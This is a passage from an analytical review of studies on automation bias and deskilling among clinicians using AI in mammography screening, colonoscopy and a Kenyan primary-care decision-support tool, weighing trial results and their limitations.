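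A more worrying result came from 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without. They caught 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without it. One explanation is automation bias, in which radiologists take the absence of a CAD mark as evidence that there is no cancer. Lehman and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which radiologists were less likely to act on certain visible cancers if CAD had not marked them. In 2007, Carl D'Orsi, one of Fenton's co-authors, had warned radiologists not to abandon a suspicion because CAD had failed to mark it.

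But radiologists may have used CAD for the more difficult mammograms. Lehman and colleagues urge caution because this was a subgroup analysis, and the confidence interval for the odds ratio was wide (0.29 to 0.97). They did not report whether the gap grew as these radiologists gained experience with CAD.

### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

Screening records seldom show whether a mark, or the lack of one, changed a radiologist's mind. Researchers can test this more directly by giving readers deliberately wrong advice. In the best-known mammography example, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions from a simulated AI, and 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy dropped by 57 percentage points among moderately experienced readers, almost as much as among inexperienced ones. Even very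 experienced readers rated fewer than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions correctly.

Inexperienced readers were also more biased towards the supposed AI's suggestion when it rated a mammogram as more suspicious than it was. They scored 4.0 on the researchers' measure of this bias, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced ones. Dratsch said in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* that he had expected wrong suggestions to influence less experienced readers, but was surprised by how much they affected experts.

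The size of these drops needs careful interpretation. The radiologists had suggestions for every mammogram, so the experiment compared right advice with wrong advice and did not measure their accuracy without advice. Some of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions might have been hard to rate anyway. The radiologists also had to choose the exact category on the standard BI-RADS scale, where 1 means normal and 2 means a harmless finding. Choosing 2 instead of 1 counts as an error, although neither leads to a recall.

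A small experiment on brain scans did include unaided readings. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 scans with and without AI, which wrongly marked an aneurysm on some of them. On those scans, inexperienced readers gave the "unremarkable" rating in 19 of 30 readings without AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers gave it in 19 of 30 both times. Expertise seemed to protect readers fully here but only partly in the mammography experiment, though with three readers at each level, the difference may not mean much.

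In both experiments, "experience" means experience reading scans. A radiologist with 20 years of practice may never have used an AI tool, while a trainee may have used one daily since starting. The results therefore suggest which readers are most at risk when they first use AI, but they do not show how a reader's reliance changes with use.

### When the AI misses a cancer

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues at the University of Nottingham (2026) tracked the eye movements of ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, as they read 60 mammograms. Six weeks later, the readers assessed the same mammograms with a commercial AI tool, which displayed a prompt on any area that it scored at 10 or more out of 100 for suspicion.

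The researchers chose the mammograms so that the AI would often be wrong. It had marked the cancer in 26 cases and missed it in 14. Among the 20 women without cancer, it had wrongly marked 14 and left six unmarked.

For the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The readers also looked around less with AI, making 0.44 *fixations* (pauses of the eye on one spot) per second, compared with 0.47 without it.

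This change in fixation rate is small for such a large drop in detection, at less than one fixation over a 25-second reading. Some readers may have looked straight at the cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it. An average fixation rate for the whole image cannot distinguish these readers from those who never looked at the right place.

The readers seemed to cope better with false alarms. For the 14 healthy women the AI wrongly marked, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, takes this as a sign that radiologists' scepticism about the AI's prompts is reasonably well calibrated.

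Part of the result could reflect readers becoming less inclined to recall anyone, which would also make them miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms. In the second round, the typical reader went from recalling 10 of the 14 women whose cancer the AI had missed to five or six, and from 11 of the 14 healthy women to eight or nine. Every reader did the unaided round first, so the study cannot rule out a change unrelated to AI. A comparison group that read without AI both times would have helped show whether recalls fell anyway.

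Some of the AI's "false alarms" may also have reassured readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when they worked alone. When they saw the AI's three prompts, scored 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, only two marked anything. They may have read those low scores as advice not to worry. If so, they were following the AI rather than overruling it. A prompt with a score of 90 on a healthy breast would better test their scepticism.

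Searching less is not always harmful. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI, and they spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. Twelve radiologists read 150 mammograms in this study (Hall, 2025). Looking mainly at the areas the AI marks saves effort when it has marked the cancer. In the Nottingham study, the researchers had selected many cases in which the software had not marked the cancer.

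### What a single session can show

These experiments show that wrong advice can influence even experienced readers, and that readers don't need months of use to become susceptible. Dratsch's readers had seen only ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one could appear. The researchers meant those ten to build trust, but no comparison group started without them, so the effect of even this short run is unknown.

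The Nottingham readers had limited experience with AI, according to Hall's 2026 article, so their results show susceptibility early in use but not how it changes over months. With more experience, the readers might have learned which cancers the tool tends to miss and searched harder for them, or they might have searched less as correct results accumulated. In an editorial on the study, the radiologist Paola Clauser raised a version of the second possibility, warning that readers who are used to an AI performing well might not notice if a software update made it worse.

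To find out, researchers could give the same readers a similar test after they had used AI in the clinic for a year, and compare them with colleagues who had not used it. The test would need new mammograms so that readers could not answer from memory.

Errors were also far more common in these tests than in real screening. The advice was wrong in 30% of the main set in Dratsch's experiment and in 47% of the Nottingham cases. Readers who notice so many errors may trust the AI less than they would in a clinic, so the tests may underestimate their reliance.

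Cancer was also far more common in the Nottingham mammograms, two-thirds of which showed it, than in screening, where fewer than one in 100 do. Readers behave differently when they expect to find disease. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes a test with a large share of cancers in which AI lowered sensitivity by 7%, raised specificity by 28% and cut the average reading time from 21 seconds to 13. Even without AI, the radiologists in the test caught markedly more of the cancers, and recalled markedly more healthy women, than the readers who had originally screened the same mammograms. AI's effects could therefore be smaller in the clinic, where radiologists working without it would make fewer needless recalls for it to prevent and detect fewer cancers that it could cause them to miss.

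Readers can be highly susceptible to an AI's omissions and still find more cancers with it than without it, if the omissions are rare enough. As a rough calculation, suppose 8 of every 1,000 women screened have cancer and the AI misses one cancer in ten. A reader would meet a cancer that the AI had missed about once in 1,250 mammograms, whereas the Nottingham readers met one in every four or five. If the reader's sensitivity for such cancers fell from 71% to 39%, as in the experiment, screening would miss about 0.26 more cancers per 1,000 women. An AI that helped readers find one extra cancer per 1,000 women would more than make up for this.

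The rarity of these cases also limits what readers can learn from practice. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes that German screening radiologists interpret hundreds of images a week. A radiologist who reads 250 mammograms a week would see a cancer that the AI had missed about once every five weeks. In the same five weeks, she would see more than a thousand mammograms on which the AI correctly marked no cancer. If she also missed the cancer, she might not find out for a year or more, if at all.

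### Recent screening trials

The largest randomised test of current AI in mammography is MASAI, a trial in the Swedish screening programme, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Lund University explains that in the AI group, the software marked suspicious findings and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. About 90% of the AI group's mammograms went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

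The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports on 53,043 women in an AI group and 52,872 in a standard group, enrolled between April 2021 and December 2022. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and that they had 44% fewer mammograms to read with AI.

The final results also cover *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed between a screening that did not find them and the next scheduled one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the result met the trial's criterion for showing that AI was not appreciably worse. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without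 it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

These results are much better than CAD's, and they come from a randomised trial in routine screening. But they do not isolate the effect of prompts on a reader's judgement, because the AI also determined how many people read each mammogram. Radiologists may also read a mammogram more carefully when they know it is one of the few with a high score.

Studies outside trials have found similar results. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that with AI, cancer detection in the Danish programme rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. In a German study of 463,094 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled about the same share of women. Neither study randomised women, so differences between the women or the radiologists may account for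 some of the gains.

MASAI lasted long enough for its readers to form habits. Even if 50 radiologists had shared the AI group's mammograms, each would have read more than 1,000 on average. But Gommers and colleagues mention no run-in period in their abstract, and no analysis of how the readers' performance changed during the trial.

In the trial's interim results, which covered the first 80,033 participants, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it. If these women were split about equally between the groups, the overall rates of 6.4 and 5.0 imply that the remaining 26,000 or so had rates of about 7.3 with AI and 4.7 without. The gap between the groups would have grown from 1.0 to roughly 2.6 per 1,000.

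This pattern could have arisen because readers were getting better at using the AI, but it could also be due to chance. Among the later women, only about 95 cancers were in the AI group and 60 in the standard group, and rounding in the published rates adds uncertainty. There is no sign that the benefit faded.

The recall rate did not obviously change either. In the interim analysis, radiologists recalled 2.2% of women when using AI and 2.0% without it. In the full trial, the cancer detection rate was 1.29 times as high with AI, and the share of recalled women who had cancer was 1.19 times as high. Dividing 1.29 by 1.19 gives a recall rate about 1.08 times as high with AI, close to the interim ratio.

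A trial of this size could still fail to detect that readers were increasingly trusting the AI when it marked nothing. On the earlier assumptions, about 42 women in the AI group would have had cancers that the AI missed. If readers' sensitivity for those cancers had fallen from 39% to 20% with practice, they would have missed about eight more. The AI group had about 82 interval cancers, and chance alone could easily change that number by more than eight. Researchers would be more likely to detect the change if they looked only at cancers the AI had failed to mark and compared how many readers caught early and late in the trial.

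## Colonoscopy with AI, and what happens when the AI is switched off

Colonoscopy is one of the few areas of medicine where researchers have measured how clinicians perform without AI after getting used to working with it. In a colonoscopy, an *endoscopist* passes a flexible camera to the far end of the large bowel, then inspects the lining on a screen while slowly withdrawing the camera. She looks for growths called *polyps*, especially *adenomas*, the polyps most likely to turn into cancer if not removed.

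Endoscopists miss about a quarter of adenomas, according to an estimate cited in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (Altal, Jadallah and colleagues, 2026). Some never come into view, for instance because they lie behind a fold. Others appear on the screen, but the endoscopist does not notice them. Detection software can only help with the second problem. It analyses the video in real time and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp.

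The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is her *adenoma detection rate*, the share of colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma. European guidelines set a minimum of 25% and American ones 35%. Altal and colleagues note that each extra percentage point is associated with a roughly 3% lower risk of cancer appearing before the next scheduled examination.

### Large gains at first, mixed results later

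The first randomised trials found large gains in adenoma detection. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes two of them, by Wang and colleagues and by Repici and colleagues. The extra adenomas in Repici's trial were mostly smaller than a centimetre. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a pooled analysis of 44 trials with more than 36,000 patients, in which the detection rate was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without.

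Later results were less consistent. *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* reports an international randomised trial in which experienced endoscopists did not find significantly more adenomas with AI. It also cites a trial by Karsenti and colleagues that found only a small gain. At Stanford, a three-month trial in routine practice found no benefit, and the endoscopy unit stopped using the software. An abstract in *Late‐breaking trials in IBD* describes another trial in which AI made almost no difference. But Lagström, Bräuner and colleagues (2025), in *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, found a large gain at four Danish centres that alternated two weeks with AI and two weeks without.

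| Trial | Detection rate without AI | Detection rate with AI | Difference, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, 1,058 patients | 20.3% | 29.1% | +8.8 |
| Repici, 685 patients | 40.4% | 54.8% | +14.4 |
| Karsenti, over 2,000 patients | 33.7% | 37.5% | +3.8 |
| Stanford | 41.8% | 40.1% | −1.7 |
| Lagström and colleagues, 795 patients | 46.6% | 59.1% | +12.5 |
| *Late‐breaking trials in IBD*, 1,373 patients | 53.9% | 54.7% | +0.8 |

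AI has sometimes helped in routine use too. In *A retrospective cohort study evaluating the impact of computer-aided detection*, three endoscopists at a rural American hospital raised their combined detection rate from 30.1% to 35.8% after they started using AI.

*Habituation* could explain the smaller gains if endoscopists paid attention to the boxes at first and later ignored them. Some endoscopists do without the software when they can. In a study cited by Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, endoscopists who could choose when to use the software switched it on in 52.1% of procedures, and detection did not improve. But the Stanford trial lasted only three months, so habituation would have had to set in quickly. A direct test would compare the gain in each endoscopist's first AI-assisted procedures with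 the gain in her later ones.

*Enthusiasm* is another possible explanation. Endoscopists can see whether the AI is on, and those who believe in it may search harder when it is on or relax when it is off. This is also true in routine practice, so enthusiasm would explain the difference only if endoscopists in the early trials were more enthusiastic. Extra time does not explain the Danish gain, because procedures averaged about 30 minutes with and without AI.

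The third explanation is that good endoscopists have little room to improve. The letter *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* argues that the value of AI depends partly on how well endoscopists already perform. But the table doesn't show a simple relationship. The two largest gains came in trials with rates of 40.4% and 46.6% without AI, while Karsenti's endoscopists started from a lower rate and gained little.

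When the detection rate is already high, AI can still help endoscopists find more adenomas without raising the rate, because a second adenoma in the same patient does not change it. In *Impact of an artificial intelligence‐aided endoscopic diagnosis system on improving endoscopy quality*, AI did not change Japanese trainees' detection rate but did reduce the share of adenomas they missed. This probably does not explain the null result in the 1,373-patient trial, because endoscopists there found slightly fewer adenomas per colonoscopy with AI (1.17) than without it (1.24).

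Differences between patients may also have affected some results. The Danish AI group included more people returning for checks after earlier polyps (22.3% against 14.2%), and such patients tend to have more adenomas. But AI still appeared to raise detection, from 58.1% to 74.4%, when Lagström and colleagues looked only at screening patients.

None of these explanations accounts for all the results. Using AI may also have made endoscopists worse at the unaided procedures in the comparison group, which would have led some trials to overstate AI's benefit.

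### Four Polish centres before and after AI

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) raised this possibility in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, after studying four Polish centres. The centres had introduced detection software in late 2021 for the randomised ACCEPT trial. From then on, the software switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others.

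Budzyń and colleagues compared unaided diagnostic colonoscopies from about three months before and after the launch. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the launch, to give endoscopists time to get used to the AI. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had practised for an average of 27.6 years.

They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 unaided procedures (28.4%) before the launch and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after it. The fall was 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89).

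If the usual link between detection and later cancer held, a lasting six-point fall in the detection rate would mean about 20% more cancers between examinations. But endoscopists found about as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as before (0.063 per colonoscopy, compared with 0.062). They may mainly have missed small adenomas, although advanced ones were too rare for the study to rule out a substantial change.

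This was a before-and-after study, so anything else that changed between the two periods could have affected the result. The most obvious change came on 1 January 2022, when Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. This allowed the centres to take more diagnostic patients from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic procedures in the study, with or without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382.

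Patients who had been waiting may have been less likely to have adenomas. The later patients were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 rather than 62, which would lower detection, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for both age and sex, though they divided age only into under 60 and 60 or over. They did not know why 37% of the patients had been referred.

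Busier endoscopists may also have withdrawn the camera faster. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on withdrawal times, which Zhou considers an important omission because a faster inspection can miss more adenomas.

In the second period, endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures with AI, which was 2.9 points more than without AI but 3.1 points less than before the launch. Two interpretations fit these three rates equally well. One is that using AI lowered the endoscopists' unaided performance by six points and that switching it on restored only about half of this. The other is that the new patients or heavier workload lowered detection by six points across all procedures, while AI raised it by about three, as it might in any trial.

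Data from centres that had not introduced AI could have shown which interpretation was right. If their detection rates had also fallen that winter, the suspension of screening would be a likely cause. A difference-in-differences analysis, like the one Liu and colleagues used for CT reports in Beijing, would then have subtracted the shared fall.

The fall was also uneven, with detection dropping from 39.7% to 27.6% at the centre with the highest initial rate and from 24.7% to 20.2% at the other three combined. A confidence interval for the second change would just include zero. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the large drops may partly reflect *regression to the mean*. A centre that has had an unusually good few months will probably do less well in the next few, whether or not it introduces AI.

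Even if AI caused the fall, the endoscopists may not have lost much skill. They averaged only about 39 AI-assisted procedures each in the data, plus some among the excluded cases, which is very little exposure to undo almost three decades of practice. It seems more likely that they became less attentive, perhaps because they had started to wait for the AI's boxes and kept doing so when it was off. Budzyń and colleagues also suggest that endoscopists became less motivated and less focused.

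Budzyń and colleagues cite an eye-tracking experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less when they used AI. As Zhou points out, the experiment does not show how endoscopists search after the AI is switched off.

### A Norwegian trial that took the AI away

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics as they worked without AI, then with it, and then without it again, aiming for at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. Seven were inexperienced, with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies, and six had done more than 1,000.

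The main outcome was the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Norway's national registry uses this measure because a pathologist does not need to examine the polyp. Pedersen and colleagues analysed 5,013 colonoscopies.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced endoscopists | 216 of 678 (31.9%) | 257 of 651 (39.5%) | 173 of 476 (36.3%) |
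| Experienced endoscopists | 304 of 1,075 (28.3%) | 291 of 1,088 (26.7%) | 284 of 1,045 (27.2%) |

The inexperienced endoscopists found more polyps with AI. The odds ratio, adjusted for patients' age, sex and reason for referral, was 1.43 (1.11 to 1.84), and all seven had a higher detection rate than before. AI made no significant difference to the experienced group. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that experienced endoscopists may be less enthusiastic about the software and so use it less effectively.

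After the AI was gone, the inexperienced group's detection rate was still 4.4 points higher than at the start, but most of that rise could have come from a change in who did the colonoscopies rather than a lasting benefit. The three endoscopists with the highest initial rates did 41% of the group's procedures in the first phase and 71% in the last. Three of the seven did only 14 to 25 each in the last phase, and all three had started with rates below 30%. If every endoscopist had kept her original rate, this shift alone would have raised the group's rate from 31.9% to 35.8%. When the analysis allowed for each endoscopist's usual detection rate, the odds ratio was only 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34).

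However, the odds ratio of 1.03 is not adjusted for changes in the patients. In the last phase, the inexperienced group's patients were older, and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease (15.1%, down from 25.8%). Endoscopists find more polyps in older patients and fewer in those with this disease, so both changes would make performance look better than it was. An adjusted estimate would probably be lower.

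### What the null result can exclude

AI may have had a lasting effect even though the odds ratio is close to 1. For the inexperienced group, the confidence interval is compatible with a final detection rate of about 27% to 38.5%, compared with 31.9% at the start. If the patient mix had not changed, the interval would rule out a fall of much more than five percentage points. It would also narrowly rule out the endoscopists having kept all of the benefit they had with AI, but they could have kept most of it.

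The experienced group is a better comparison with Budzyń's endoscopists, and on that comparison the studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The group's odds ratio was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12), which is compatible with a final detection rate between about 23% and 31%. The Polish estimate of 0.69 lies outside this interval, but the Polish interval extends to 0.89, so a fall in detection of about four percentage points would fit both studies. If the true effects in the two countries were the same, chance would produce a gap at least this large between the estimates about 7% of the time.

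The Norwegian trial was also less likely to detect a moderate change than planned. Pedersen and colleagues aimed for 688 colonoscopies per phase in each experience group, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 35%. By the standard formula, this would take about 1,370 per phase. With the numbers they had, the chance of detecting a real five-point fall after AI was less than half in the inexperienced group and about three-quarters in the experienced group.

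Even these estimates may be optimistic, because the results depend on only a few people. Three of the six experienced endoscopists had higher detection rates at the end than at the start, and three had lower rates. One endoscopist's rate fell from 36.1% to 28.5%, while another's rose from 14.3% to 27.7%, though the second did only 47 procedures in the last phase. If endoscopists really respond to AI so differently, another six could easily have a different average.

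### Why the two studies might differ

| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
| Unaided procedures, before and after | 795 and 648 | 1,753 and 1,521 |
| Endoscopist finds at least one | Adenoma or cancer | Polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Average AI-assisted procedures each | About 39, plus some excluded ones | About 134 |
| Use of AI during the final measurement | Continued on other days | Ended |

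The difference in outcome measures could hide deskilling in Norway. If endoscopists who are used to AI mainly overlook tiny adenomas, their adenoma detection rate would fall, but they might find just as many polyps of 5 mm or more. The Norwegian measure also depends on endoscopists' estimates of polyp size, which Pedersen and colleagues think may be too high when the endoscopist is inexperienced.

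Exposure to AI also differed. The Norwegians had used it for more procedures but had stopped by the final measurement, whereas the Polish endoscopists were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear after the AI is removed. They could check this in their own data by comparing each endoscopist's first few weeks without AI with later weeks. If the Polish fall came from waiting for the AI's boxes, the effect should be largest in those first weeks.

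The fixed order of the phases is another problem, especially for the inexperienced group, whose last-phase colonoscopies took place on average 17 months after their first-phase ones. If these endoscopists would have improved over that time through ordinary practice without AI, unchanged performance could mean that AI had held them back, which would also count as deskilling.

They might not have improved even without AI. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study in which trainees' detection rates stayed level after their first 300 colonoscopies. A comparison group that never used AI would have shown whether to expect improvement. This problem is smaller in the Polish study, which covered only six months and very experienced endoscopists, but that study has a different problem, the sudden change in patients and workload.

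The order of the phases matters less when judging the benefit during AI use. Steady improvement with practice could explain why the inexperienced group found more polyps in the second phase, but not why most of that gain disappeared in the third.

### Replies and a three-year study from Japan

In a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that Budzyń and colleagues had observed *skill reallocation*. When software reliably spots polyps, an endoscopist may put less effort into spotting them and more into exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what to do about each polyp. This need not harm patients as long as the AI is on. But if reallocation had worked well in Poland, one would expect detection with AI to be at least as high as before the launch, and it was lower.

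Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that rigorous trials should now test whether the effect is real. They repeated their concern that deskilling in the control groups of earlier trials could have exaggerated the benefit of AI. Zhou thinks this is hard to judge without knowing whether the endoscopists in each trial's control group had used AI.

The most reassuring evidence comes from Okumura and colleagues, who studied 53 endoscopists and 4,712 colonoscopies over three years. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), endoscopists whose initial detection rate was at least 25% kept improving in their unaided procedures, while those who started lower did not change significantly.

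An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, goes too far in calling this study the first robust evidence that long-term use of AI does not deskill endoscopists. Endoscopists may improve over three years for many reasons, and the study can't show whether they would have improved more without AI. It also took place at a single centre, and the software's developers were among its authors.

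The editorial also misdescribes the Polish study, stating that detection fell especially among less experienced endoscopists. All 19 were highly experienced.

*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese data, points out that endoscopists found more large adenomas without AI than with it, and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. It suggests that the software distracts endoscopists with trivial polyps. But invasive cancers are usually much easier to see than tiny polyps, so such a large gap seems more likely to come from some remaining difference between the patients, even though Okumura and colleagues had matched the two groups.

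### Trainees who learn with AI

An experienced endoscopist who comes to rely on AI can fall back on skills she learned without it, but a trainee who has always had AI may never develop those skills. The trainee might, however, learn what subtle polyps look like from the boxes the AI draws around suspected polyps.

AI helps trainees find more adenomas while it is on. Altal and colleagues combined five randomised trials of trainees and other less experienced endoscopists, with 3,158 patients. AI raised adenoma detection by about 7 percentage points but did not increase the detection of advanced adenomas. Bernhofer, Prosenz and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of artificial intelligence on the adenoma detection rate*, found a larger difference at an Austrian hospital, where trainees had a detection rate of 42.9% with AI, compared with 21.5% among trainees in earlier years. That comparison is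 weak, and neither result shows how the trainees would perform unaided. Altal and colleagues caution that their findings do not establish that training with AI makes endoscopists more competent when they work independently.

Orzeszko and colleagues compared three endoscopists who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it, using the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each performed without AI after training. The AI-trained group found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the other group. The AI-trained group also found more *sessile lesions*, which are flatter and easier to miss (12.5% against 7.1%).

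These results are the opposite of deskilling, and Orzeszko and colleagues think frequent alerts may have taught the trainees to inspect the bowel more carefully. The AI-trained endoscopists took a median of 9 minutes to withdraw the camera, compared with 8 in the other group, although withdrawal times were missing for 38% of procedures.

The study had 6,000 patients but only six endoscopists, who were not randomly assigned to a type of training. Orzeszko and colleagues cite evidence that trainees' detection rates range from 14% to 36%. If such rates typically differ from the average by about 5 percentage points, two randomly chosen groups of three trainees would often differ by 4 or 5 points even if everyone had trained in the same way. The confidence interval for the difference in adenoma detection, from 2.9 to 7.6 points, is too narrow because it was calculated as if the patients were independent,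 without accounting for variation between endoscopists.

Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend that trainees regularly practise with the AI off. In the same correspondence, van de Sande and colleagues recommend this for practising endoscopists as well, and want hospitals to track performance with and without AI separately. Such tracking would work better for a whole department than for one person. A hospital would need about 820 of one endoscopist's unaided colonoscopies from before she started using AI, and another 820 from afterwards, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. The Polish endoscopists averaged 42 before and 34 after.

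## A language-model assistant in Kenyan primary care clinics

The colonoscopy studies covered different countries and software, so they cannot show how a single tool's effect changes over time. Penda Health, a private network of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has a more continuous record. It introduced an AI assistant called AI Consult in February 2024 and rebuilt it in January 2025. Less than three months later, researchers began a randomised trial of the new version in the same clinics.

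Most of Penda's patients see a *clinical officer*, who has three years of training and a one-year internship and diagnoses and prescribes without a doctor. AI Consult sends the officer's notes, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o, a *large language model*. The model was trained on vast amounts of text and can comment on the notes in ordinary language.

### An assistant that officers had to ask

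In the first version, officers had to click a button and choose the kind of feedback they wanted. For *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) analysed logs from 258,106 visits and interviewed staff. Officers' use of the tool rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months.

Officers preferred short answers. They chose a summary of no more than a paragraph in 61% of requests, a treatment plan in 23% and a comprehensive review in 15%. Penda had added the summary option after officers complained that the original answers were too long for a busy clinic.

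Seven of the staff interviewed said they had been sceptical at first or afraid that the tool would replace them. Their confidence grew with training and support from colleagues. But officers still often bypassed the tool when a case looked familiar, and six said they used it only for complex or unclear cases. Staff also complained of slow internet and of advice to use drugs not available in Kenya.

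Obong'o and colleagues attribute some of the bypassing to overconfidence. Any tool that responds only when asked has this weakness, because a clinician who is wrong but feels sure has no reason to ask.

The 47% figure measures *uptake*, the share of visits in which officers used the tool. It does not measure reliance, because an officer can ask for advice and then ignore it. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians examined 1,469 visits in which officers had requested the comprehensive review. In 62% of these visits, the officer changed nothing in her notes in response. Yet officers gave a thumbs up to 99.5% of the tool's answers that they rated.

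The reviewers considered 115 of the AI's responses (7.8%) potentially harmful, and judged that officers had at least partly followed 67 of them (58%). The officers' original notes contained a safety concern in 547 cases, and officers used the AI's advice to remove or reduce the risk in only 118 of these (22%). Agweyu and colleagues conclude that officers were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice.

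This comparison is probably unfair to the officers, who had to change their notes to benefit from helpful advice. The researchers audited the responses rated as major safety concerns and found that most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment an officer had already written down. The officer could "follow" such advice by leaving her notes unchanged. In Wang and Baiocchi's terms, her decision was always aligned with the AI's, so the AI had failed to catch her mistake but had not caused it.

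### Green, yellow and red

The second version checks every visit automatically. It runs whenever the officer fills in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medication, and moves on (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). Penda had first tried running it only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained her plan to the patient and found it awkward to change.

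The model receives the notes so far, together with Kenyan guidelines and examples of minor and serious problems. It returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action:

- Green means no concern, and the officer sees a tick.
- Yellow means a moderate concern. A bell appears, and the officer can open the message or ignore it.
- Red means a possible danger to the patient. The officer must read and acknowledge a pop-up before she can continue, but she does not have to change her decision. If she does change it, the model checks the notes again.

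Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought he had a cold until the tool showed a yellow alert with advice to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a murmur, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Njeri said she would otherwise have sent the boy home, so this was reliance in the strict sense on correct advice.

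The second version runs on every visit, so uptake no longer reflects officers' behaviour. Penda instead tracked the *left-in-red rate*, the share of visits in which the model's last rating of at least one part of the notes was still red.

### Errors in nearly 40,000 visits

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared 57 officers who had it with 49 who did not. They report 39,849 visits, although the visits in the two groups add up to 39,579. For officers without access, the software ran in shadow mode, so Penda knew which warnings they would have seen. OpenAI funded the study, and several of the researchers worked for OpenAI or Penda.

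A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which group the officer was in. Korom and colleagues treated the first month as an induction period and based their main results on the remaining seven weeks. The error rates in the table are approximations calculated from the published reductions.

| Type of error | Rate without AI, main period | Rate with AI, main period | Relative reduction, first month (95% interval) | Relative reduction, main period (95% interval) |
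|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

Some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. Officers with AI wrote longer notes, and the physicians could judge only what the officers had written down. This matters most for history-taking, where an officer may ask the right question but not record the answer. The physicians also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error.

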